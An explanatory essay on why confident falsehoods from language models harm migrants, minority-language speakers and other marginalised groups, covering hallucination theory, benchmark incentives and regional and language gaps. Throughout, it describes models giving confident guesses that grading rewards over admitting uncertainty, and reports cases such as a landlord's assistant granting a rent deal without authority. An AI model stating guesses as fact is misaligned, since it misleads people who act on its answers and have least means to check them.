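# Why confident falsehoods from language models do more harm to marginalised communities

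## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they once took to a search engine, a library or a lawyer. Some of the answers are false, but they are usually written as fluently and confidently as the true ones. Since about 2021, researchers have treated this as a social hazard as well as a technical fault. One argument is that confident false answers do the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged, including migrants, disabled people, speakers of languages with little presence online, racial minorities and others whom institutions serve poorly.

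United States asylum law shows how such harm could happen. Officials generally refuse applications from people who have been in the country for more than a year. Lind (2026) used this rule in *AI Isn't Ready to Tackle Immigration Law* to show what a chatbot can miss. A person who has never heard of the limit has no reason to mention when they arrived, so the chatbot answers without that date, and so authoritatively that the person has no hint that anything is missing. Suppose someone who has been in the country for ten months asks how to apply and gets a clear account of the form, the evidence and the interview, but not the deadline. They spend three months collecting documents and file in month thirteen. Every sentence of the answer may have been true, but it left the false impression that there was time. A lawyer would have asked for the date of arrival at the first meeting. Someone with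 nobody to ask learns of the limit only when their application is refused, which can lead to deportation.

The example is hypothetical, but testing has found real gaps in models' answers about US immigration law. *Immigration Bench* (2026), a test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, consists of 262 expert-written questions on the subject. At the end of October 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75.44%. The score presumably gives credit for partial answers, since even the best performer answered incompletely in the vast majority of scenarios, according to Lind's summary of the company's report. On rules from 2025 and 2026, models that could search the web supplied less than a third of what the experts were looking for.

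### What the words mean

A hallucination here is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. The term covers an invented court case with a realistic citation, but not a story about dragons or a wrong guess that comes with "I am not sure". *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines the word similarly, as a statement without qualifying language that a competent expert would judge incoherent, incorrect or unverified. In one of its examples, about voters asking when early voting starts, models gave wrong dates. When users told a model to describe the clicks leading from an official website to its source, it described pages that did not exist.

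Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Most measured a single error rate, which can count "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer as the same error. The audit also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate the two and four said they had done so in their own work. The distinction matters for harm because "I don't know" prompts the reader to look elsewhere, while a confident wrong answer gives no sign that it needs checking. A single rate may therefore give the same score to a model that often answers "I don't know" and one that often gives confident wrong answers.

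*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several objections to the word "hallucination", including the philosophical objection that a model does not misperceive anything but generates text without regard to whether it is true. The paper also objects that the usual categories sort errors by how the text relates to a source or to the facts, and leave out how it relates to the reader. This second objection bears more directly on harm, because the same label can cover a hedged error that the reader discounts and a confident one that the reader acts on.

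The illusion of expertise is a reader's impression, drawn from fluency, detail and assurance, that a text comes from someone who knows the subject. Norman and colleagues describe models as producing text that "impersonates the writing of experts", which readers then credit with expertise. Good prose used to be a rough but fair test of knowledge, because a person who can write three orderly paragraphs on drug interactions has usually studied them. A language model can write those paragraphs equally well when the content is wrong. The impression is sometimes justified, since current models answer many specialist questions correctly, but it does not help a reader tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Experiments are needed to establish how strongly it affects people, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, still described the persuasive power of the authoritative tone as speculative.

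A marginalised community is a group with less power, wealth, institutional access or public voice than others, for example because of race, language, disability, migration status, gender identity or colonisation. The group may be large, and some members may be well placed in other ways, such as an asylum applicant who is a lawyer. Part of the claim is true almost by definition. People with less access to institutions tend to have fewer people to check an answer with, and bad advice will also harm them more when it comes from a neighbour or an old leaflet. The open questions are how large this difference is, and whether language models widen it by giving these groups more false answers or more convincing ones.

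### Three forecasts from 2021

The claim draws on three papers from 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, in which researchers tried to work out what could go wrong once language models were widely used.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that people who read a text build a rough picture of what its writer believes, wants to convey and assumes the reader already knows. Readers do this even when the writer is a stranger. They also do it for a model's output, although on the paper's account no intention lies behind that output. The paper describes coherence as being "in the eye of the beholder". Bender and colleagues also held that a model puts words together without any reference to meaning. That thesis is much disputed, but readers imagine an author behind the model's words whether or not it is true.

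One example of the damage comes from machine translation. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Software translated this as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. A reader who cannot understand the original must rely on the translation, and nothing in a fluent translation shows that it is wrong.

In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) gave the name "impostor effect" to unsafe advice from a system that the user treats as an expert. They were concerned with medical questions, emergencies and talk of self-harm. In their example, from an earlier study of voice assistants, a participant told Siri that he was taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that he could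 drink until ten, a mistake that could have killed him. Siri had said nothing false about alcohol. The participant inferred the advice himself, much as Bender and colleagues would predict, so the example is better evidence of how listeners interpret responses than of false answers from language models. In a follow-up paper, *SafetyKit*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues classed the impostor effect among the "observed phenomena" of conversational systems.

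The broadest of the three forecasts came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas, including "misinformation harms". A model's false statement could leave people with wrong beliefs, lead them to make a medical or legal mistake, or encourage them to do something unethical or illegal. A statement that leaves out something critical can produce the same wrong belief without being strictly false, as in the asylum case. Weidinger and colleagues expected such errors even from powerful models, because a statistically likely sentence is not always true.

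Weidinger and colleagues also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time. People soon learn to distrust a source that is wrong half the time, but they come to rely on one that is nearly always right. They stop checking it and use it for decisions that matter, so its rare mistakes do more damage. Accepting a system's answer when it is wrong is usually called overreliance. Weidinger and colleagues introduced the argument with "arguably" and offered no measurement to support it.

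Their report marks each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The risk that people would trust human-like systems too much is "anticipated", and material harm from bad medical or legal information is "observed". But their example of that harm is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whether an invented patient should kill themselves. It replied "I think you should". The test showed that a model could produce a dangerous answer, but no patient had received it.

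The papers contain most parts of the claim about marginalised communities, but none puts them together. Weidinger and colleagues treat lower performance for some languages and social groups as a form of discrimination, under a separate heading from misinformation. Where the two subjects meet, their concern is that a model may present a majority's opinion as fact. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that systems work less well for minoritised groups but leave the matter outside their scope. Bender and colleagues write at length about marginalised people, mainly in connection with stereotypes and abuse that models learn from their training text. Even if some people get worse answers and people believe fluent answers, showing that the harm is unequal requires further evidence, and there was little in 2021.

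### Asking, being described, being decided about

A false answer can reach a person in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

The person harmed may have asked the question themselves. The asylum applicant did, and so did Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Danish man who is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026), he alleges that the chatbot gave him wrong legal guidance about withholding rent, which contributed to his eviction and homelessness. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they illustrate how the same person can ask the question, believe the answer, miss the error and be harmed by it.

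People do not always know that they are asking a model. Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina, owed $4,000 in rent and arranged by email to pay on the last day of November. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the emails came from the landlord's AI assistant and carried no notice of this. She had good reason to believe them, because they contained details she expected only the office to know, such as the hole in her bathroom ceiling. Within days she received an eviction notice, and the leasing office told her that the assistant had granted the extension by mistake.

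A false answer can also harm the people it describes. An employer, teacher or neighbour may believe a model's false account of a people's history or of what a disability involves. The people described may never see the account, so they can't correct it.

Finally, someone else may use a model to decide the person's case. The British Home Office uses two generative AI tools in asylum decisions, one to summarise the claimant's case and one to search country information and policy. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that claimants do not learn that these tools are used, and that Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Even a sceptical, well-informed claimant who is fluent in English cannot catch an error in a summary that only the caseworker reads. The man whom Israeli police arrested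 was in two of these positions, because the translation misdescribed him and officers acted on it.

### The harm as a product of four factors

For a single answer, the chain from error to injury can take the form of a short formula:

expected harm per answer = e × b × u × c

Here e is the chance that the answer is false, b the chance that the recipient believes a false answer, u the chance that nobody catches a believed error in time, and c the harm from an error not caught in time that remains after any appeal, refund or correction. When the person who asks is also the person harmed, all four terms describe one person's situation. In an asylum office, b is the chance that the caseworker believes a false answer, and c is the harm to the claimant.

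A worked example shows what multiplication does. Every number in it is invented, and the unit of cost is arbitrary.

| Factor | Group A | Group B | B as a multiple of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| e, answer is false | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| b, false answer is believed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| u, error is not caught in time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| c, cost | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected harm per answer | 0.015 | 0.077 | 5.1 |

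Group B suffers about five times the harm, though no single factor is more than twice as large for B as for Group A. A researcher who compared only the accuracy of the answers would find a ratio of 1.6 and might call the problem modest. If a developer closed that gap, so that both groups got false answers 5% of the time, Group B's expected harm would fall to 0.048. That would still be 3.2 times Group A's, because B's members would still have fewer ways to catch an error and more to lose from it. Halving the error rate for everyone would halve the harm to each group but leave the ratio at 5.1. Neither equalising accuracy nor improving it for everyone therefore guarantees equal harm.

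Error rates are higher than 5% or 8% for some of the questions that poor people need to ask. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test on SNAP, the US food assistance programme, the best model in June 2026 answered correctly 71.7% of the time. For those questions e is therefore about 0.28, but the test does not measure the other three factors.

The formula covers one answer, so it leaves out how often people ask, which the 99% argument depends on. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a user asks it ten questions, believes 20% of its false answers and fails to catch 30% of the ones they believe. If each missed error does 1 unit of harm, the total is 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3. Suppose another model is right 99% of the time, and the user asks it a hundred questions, believes 90% of its false answers and fails to catch 90% of those. The total is then 100 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 =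 0.81. These numbers are invented too. The better model does about a quarter of the harm per answer, 0.0081 against 0.03, but nearly three times as much in total, because the user relies on it so much more. If the user asked it only twenty questions, it would do less harm in total as well. The argument by Weidinger and colleagues can therefore hold, but whether it does in a given population depends on users' habits, which have to be measured.

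The formula does not fit well when the people harmed never use a model. An investigator could estimate the harm from a mistaken decision about one claimant. But when a false account of a community's past is repeated to thousands of readers and changes each one's mind slightly, there is no single moment when somebody believes it and someone is harmed as a result.

Averaging the factors also hides any dependence between them. Multiplying the four is correct for one kind of question and one kind of person, but across different kinds, errors may be most common where they do the most harm. Suppose that half of Group B's questions are routine, with an error rate of 0.02 and a cost of 1, and that the other half concern a legal status or a rare illness, with an error rate of 0.14 and a cost of 3. The averages are still 0.08 and 2, as in the table, but the expected harm is 0.106, more than a third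 above the table's 0.077. A study that measures error rates on one set of questions and costs on another will not detect this dependence.

The formula also omits the benefits of correct answers, which Weidinger and colleagues left aside too. Norman and colleagues note that a language model may be the only option for people with little access to a clinic. For them, the fair comparison is between the model and no advice at all. A model that is wrong 8% of the time could leave them better off overall, even while its mistakes harm them more than they harm anyone else.

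## How a language model comes to state a guess as fact

Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that answers questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to both stages. Pretraining leaves gaps that the model fills with plausible guesses, and the tests that guide post-training reward guessing over saying "I don't know". Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

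"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

### False statements from pretraining

A base model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, and pretraining raises the probability of text that resembles the training data. A program could avoid false statements by always outputting "I don't know" or by repeating true documents word for word, but it would not model language well. A good model must also give some probability to sentences that were not in its training data. Some of those sentences are false, and often nothing in their form distinguishes them from true ones. Kalai and colleagues show that errors therefore arise even when every sentence in the training text is true.

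Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. The base model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is:

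err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_judge is the share of test statements that it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text. For facts such as birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because there are far more wrong answers than right ones. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little weight could improve its training score by rescaling their probabilities. The error rate is therefore at least roughly twice the misjudgement rate.

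To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose the judge rejects 10% of the true statements and accepts 10% of the false ones, so it gets 10% of the test wrong.

- Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, so a tenth of all the falsehoods take up more than 10% of the model's output.
- The rejected true statements make up 10% of real text, so a calibrated model also gives about 10% of its output to statements below the threshold. True statements can fill very little of that space, because they are few and each has a tiny probability. Falsehoods fill the rest.

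Together the two parts come to about 20%.

A language model can easily tell true statements from false ones when a pattern separates them, as in spelling, and base models rarely misspell words. But no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so the model cannot work out the date unless the training text records it.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's rate of false statements is at least about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

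Facts that appear only once in the training text help estimate how many others are missing from it. The model doesn't necessarily get these facts wrong, since it may have memorised all of them. The method comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who used the share of observations seen only once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of the mentions in new text should concern people missing from the first. A calibrated model still produces dates for such people about as often as real text does. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of those guesses are false.

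The full theorem subtracts some corrections, which are small for large amounts of text. With 100 million training statements about birthdays, they come to about two percentage points for a well-calibrated model, so the minimum error rate in the example would be about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that at least one training method has an error rate close to the share of facts that appear once, so nobody can prove a much higher general minimum for arbitrary facts.

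Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times in the training text, or on questions that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. Most published articles appear in several lists and catalogues, so invented citations need another explanation, such as the model being too small to store every title. Kalai and colleagues add other causes, including errors in the training text and questions unlike anything in it. A model may also be poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related model R1, which spelled the word out letter by letter, correctly counted one.

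### Two groups with different records

Suppose people have written much more about Group A than Group B, and 5% of the recorded facts about Group A appear only once in the training text, compared with 40% for Group B. If the minimum error rate holds for each group separately, a base model will be wrong at least about 5% of the time on facts about Group A and 40% of the time on facts about Group B. This gap can arise even if the text contains no prejudice or false statements. These figures are invented, but researchers have measured real gaps by region and language.

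The theorem's bound covers a whole distribution of facts, so applying it to a subgroup is an extrapolation that assumes the model is also calibrated on that subgroup. Pretraining does not guarantee this. If Group B supplies 5% of all the statements, a miscalibration of 0.40 on its facts adds only 0.02 to the overall miscalibration. The model would look well calibrated overall, but the guaranteed minimum error rate for Group B would fall from 40% to zero. The model's real error rate on Group B could then be lower than 40%, for instance because it abstained, or it could be higher.

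The proof is also weak for small groups. If the training text contains only 10,000 statements about a community, one of the corrections alone is 0.90, and the theorem guarantees nothing. This is no reason to expect better answers about small communities, because the model still cannot derive an arbitrary fact that nobody recorded.

If Group B accounts for 5% of the statements, the minimum error rate for both groups combined is 6.75%, close to Group A's minimum. A developer who looked only at the combined rate would see little sign that errors were eight times as common for Group B.

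The theorem sets a minimum for how often a base model is wrong, but does not predict which wrong answer it will give. In the proof, every wrong birthday is equally likely. But some names of people, places and languages appear in text millions of times, and others hardly at all. When a model has little information about a question, it tends to produce a frequent name even when a rare one is correct. Researchers call this common token bias. A token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit.

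Such a guess can be sensible on average and still be wrong more often about some groups than others. Suppose that 70 of a country's 100 recorded poets wrote in the national language and 30 in a minority language. A model with no information about the individual poets will be right most often if it always names the national language. It will then be wrong about all 30 minority-language poets and none of the others.

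### Why post-training does not remove the guess

Post-training corrects some errors, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers who compare models by these scores will tend to favour the ones that guess.

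Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scale may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. There are only a few separate tests for hallucination, and a developer who does well on them by making a model decline to answer may lose points on the other benchmarks.

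A penalty for wrong answers reverses the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, while abstaining scores 0. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, so a three-point penalty sets the threshold at 75%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties to discourage guessing.

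The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much it would harm the person asking. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right. For someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. For someone who loses nine times as much, such as a tenant who could be evicted, it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, and "I don't know" would serve them better. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm but consider this impractical, because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the group of users. A model that uses the same confidence threshold for everyone will therefore answer too readily for people with the most to lose.

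This is an argument about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to measure how much the grading matters, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

### Why the guess sounds assured

A base model learns the form of a text as well as its content. Biographies usually give a date of birth without comment, and few break off mid-sentence because the author has forgotten it. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off in this way if its training text contains no examples. It can therefore reproduce the form of a biography accurately while guessing the date. Grading encourages such guesses, because a specific answer such as "September 30" can earn a point where "sometime in autumn" cannot.

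A model's internal signals may also indicate doubt that its answer doesn't express. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models that are small by current standards, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They gave the models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

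Before a model produces its first word, it scores every word that could come next. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference meant the model leaned towards answering. The difference correctly predicted whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

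The difference partly separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that influenced the choice, which were typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that pushed towards an answer were concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstention tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers moderately strengthened the abstention components, the models leaned towards answering 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%. But they also leaned towards abstaining on 41.5% of answerable questions, up from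 32.0%.

A small separate program used the signals from these components to decide whether to answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own tendencies were, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore already contained some of the information needed for a better decision.

This may help explain the confident tone. The model either answers or abstains, so an answer that only narrowly beat "I don't know" can read exactly like one that beat it easily. But the study did not examine wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as when someone was born, and much larger commercial models may work differently.

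### How often current models guess

The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing in commercial models with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of the questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

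Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Late October figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and the Google models at "high". At the end of October, Google had opened Carbon and Argon, the two models with the lowest rates, only to selected users.

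The rate of guessing has to be read together with accuracy, because a program that never answers would score 0%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate but answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results for every hundred questions. The first three rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

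| Per 100 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Partial answer or none | 17 | 37 |
| Score with no penalty | 65 | 59 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 48 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 13 | 45 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon under right-or-wrong grading, but Carbon scores higher with even a one-point penalty for wrong answers. Excluding partial answers, about one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. But Carbon also left about twice as many questions without a full answer.

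### Whether confident guessing is unavoidable

Some researchers hold that no language model can escape hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer several proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. One starts with a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No algorithm can solve it for every program, so a model that must reply yes or no will be wrong infinitely often.

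These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods with confidence. The first relies on a "truth" constructed to make the models fail, so it doesn't show how often they err on real birthdays or deadlines. In the second, the model must answer yes or no. A model that can abstain may leave the question open, which Mohsin and colleagues consider a different kind of failure, incompleteness.

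Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. To show that other systems can avoid it, they describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of limited use as an assistant. Their theorem implies that a language model can avoid errors only by giving up the calibration that pretraining produces, and post-training can change that calibration. Searching the web also reduces errors, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

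The AA-Omniscience results are stronger evidence than the database program because they come from capable general-purpose models. A rate of 59% cannot be unavoidable with current technology if another leading model has a rate of 4%. Gemini 4 Argon was also a capable model, not a weak one that simply refused to answer. In September it matched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on Artificial Analysis' overall index, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. Guessing can also fall quickly from one version to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

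The spread does not show how Google achieved the lower rates, and even 4% is not zero. Artificial Analysis also breaks its results down by subject, not by the people or places the questions concern. A model that usually abstains when it lacks an answer might still guess more often about communities that little has been written about.

A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would still treat the two groups unequally. If it lacked 5% of the facts that people asked about Group A and 40% of those about Group B, it would state no falsehoods about either group, but it would say "I don't know" eight times as often when asked about Group B. That is safer than giving a false answer, but it leaves people who have nowhere else to look without an answer.

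## Which people, places and languages get more false answers

If models have less information about some places and work less well in some languages, people who ask about those places or in those languages should get more wrong answers. Some studies ask questions in English about different parts of the world, while others ask similar questions in several languages. Most results show the expected gaps, but their size varies greatly. Many of the scores also count an incomplete answer or an "I don't know" as a failure, just like a false statement.

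### Questions about different parts of the world

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 English questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the American college football teams that went undefeated in a given period. Annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables covering more than 60 countries, and the models answered from memory. Models of every family and size did worst on questions about Africa and Asia and best on questions about the Americas and Europe.

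Models score low on this test mostly because they don't know the facts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6% from memory and 84.7% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. This fits the idea that models fail on facts that rarely appear in their training text, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not repeat the reading experiment for each continent.

The continent ranking does not show whether answers about Africa contain more false statements or only leave more out, because a model loses marks for both. If the correct list has four items, a model that gives three of them and adds two false ones scores 67%, the same as a model that gives two of them and adds nothing false. Questions about North America also make up 78% of the test, so the results for other continents rest on far fewer questions.

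*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 600 one-sentence claims, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true claims from leading news outlets in each region, and half were false claims that the news agency AFP had debunked. Between October 2024 and January 2025, the models labelled each claim "true", "false" or "unclear". The paper counts North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South, but acknowledges that Asia-Pacific contains countries of both kinds.

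Each model labelled claims under three conditions: with only the claim, with the claim and access to Wikipedia, and with the claim and the news article it came from. The table shows the share of claims each model labelled correctly, with the figure for the North first.

| Model | Claim only | Wikipedia lookup | Source article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
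| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

When the models looked things up, the gap grew from 14 to 29 percentage points for Claude, grew slightly for Llama and stayed at 19 for GPT-4o. When given the right article, all three models did almost equally well on both halves of the world. Retrieval therefore seems to help equally only when the right document exists and the system finds it, and an encyclopedia is a poor place to look for local news. The experiment did not test searching the whole web, as today's chatbots do.

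The fall in accuracy looks worse than it was because Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as wrong. With Wikipedia, Claude answered "unclear" 285 times, up from 49, but its outright wrong labels fell from 42 to 24. GPT-4o's wrong labels fell from 26 to 7. A reader who would act on a false label was therefore safer when the models could look things up in Wikipedia.

In the published counts, Llama without Wikipedia failed on 74 Southern claims and 33 Northern ones. It answered "unclear" only seven times in 600, so it gave a definite wrong label to at least 67 Southern claims and at most 33 Northern ones. In most of these errors, the model accepted a false claim as true. This is direct evidence of a greater number of confident errors about poorer regions, though from one model that is now two years old.

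*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) offers an older comparison, from medicine. It gathered 15,275 health questions in English from 621 contributors, most of them in Africa, and compared models' scores on the expert-written multiple-choice questions with their scores on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o, the best model on the African questions, got 79.3% of them right and 88.1% of the American ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower on the African questions. But Claude 3 Sonnet scored about 65% on both sets, and OpenBioLLM 70B, a model specialised in medicine, scored eight points higher on the African questions.

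The models did better on questions that named an African city or country than on those that did not. Olatunji and colleagues called this counter-intuitive and noted that trainees, rather than senior doctors, had written most of the questions that named places. Those questions may have been easier. A place name may also be a useful clue to the diagnosis, for example when a patient has recently travelled to Uganda.

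GPT-4o answered 87% of the Kenyan expert questions correctly but only 70% of the South African ones. All 54 South African questions were about paediatrics, one of the models' weaker subjects, so the difference may be due mostly to the subject rather than the country.

### Questions in different languages

Low-resource languages are those with little digital text for a model to learn from. A model can do badly in one even when the prompt contains the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and a question that the passage answered, with 1,000 questions in each of four languages. An automatic detector then flagged any part of the answer that the passage did not support.

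| Answers with at least one unsupported part | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The languages fall in the same order for every model, and that order follows how much text exists in each language. The exact rates are less certain. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in smaller languages, which would inflate the Icelandic rates. The test also measures faithfulness to a passage, not how often the models get facts wrong when answering from memory.

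In the widest comparison, *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on health topics in 15 languages, including four low-resource ones (Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili). The models ranged from very small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the three hallucination tests used nonsensical health questions, which a model should recognise as nonsense. Another used multiple-choice questions with a confident hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that many clinicians now prefer option A.

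Gemini 1.5 Flash handled 91.8% of the nonsense questions correctly in English, 83.1% in Nepali and about 79% in Hausa, Somali and Swahili. With the misleading hint, its accuracy was 74% in English, 68% in Spanish and 57% in Somali. A Somali speaker who repeats a neighbour's mistaken advice to such a model is less likely than an English speaker to be told that it is wrong.

In a further test, Ghosh and colleagues told the models to say when they were unsure, and measured how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. This rate followed a different pattern, with most general-purpose models abstaining less in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, abstained in 70% of these cases in English, 87% in Somali and 98% in Swahili. The specialised medical models tended to abstain more in English. UltraMedical's rate was 42% in English and 26% in Somali.

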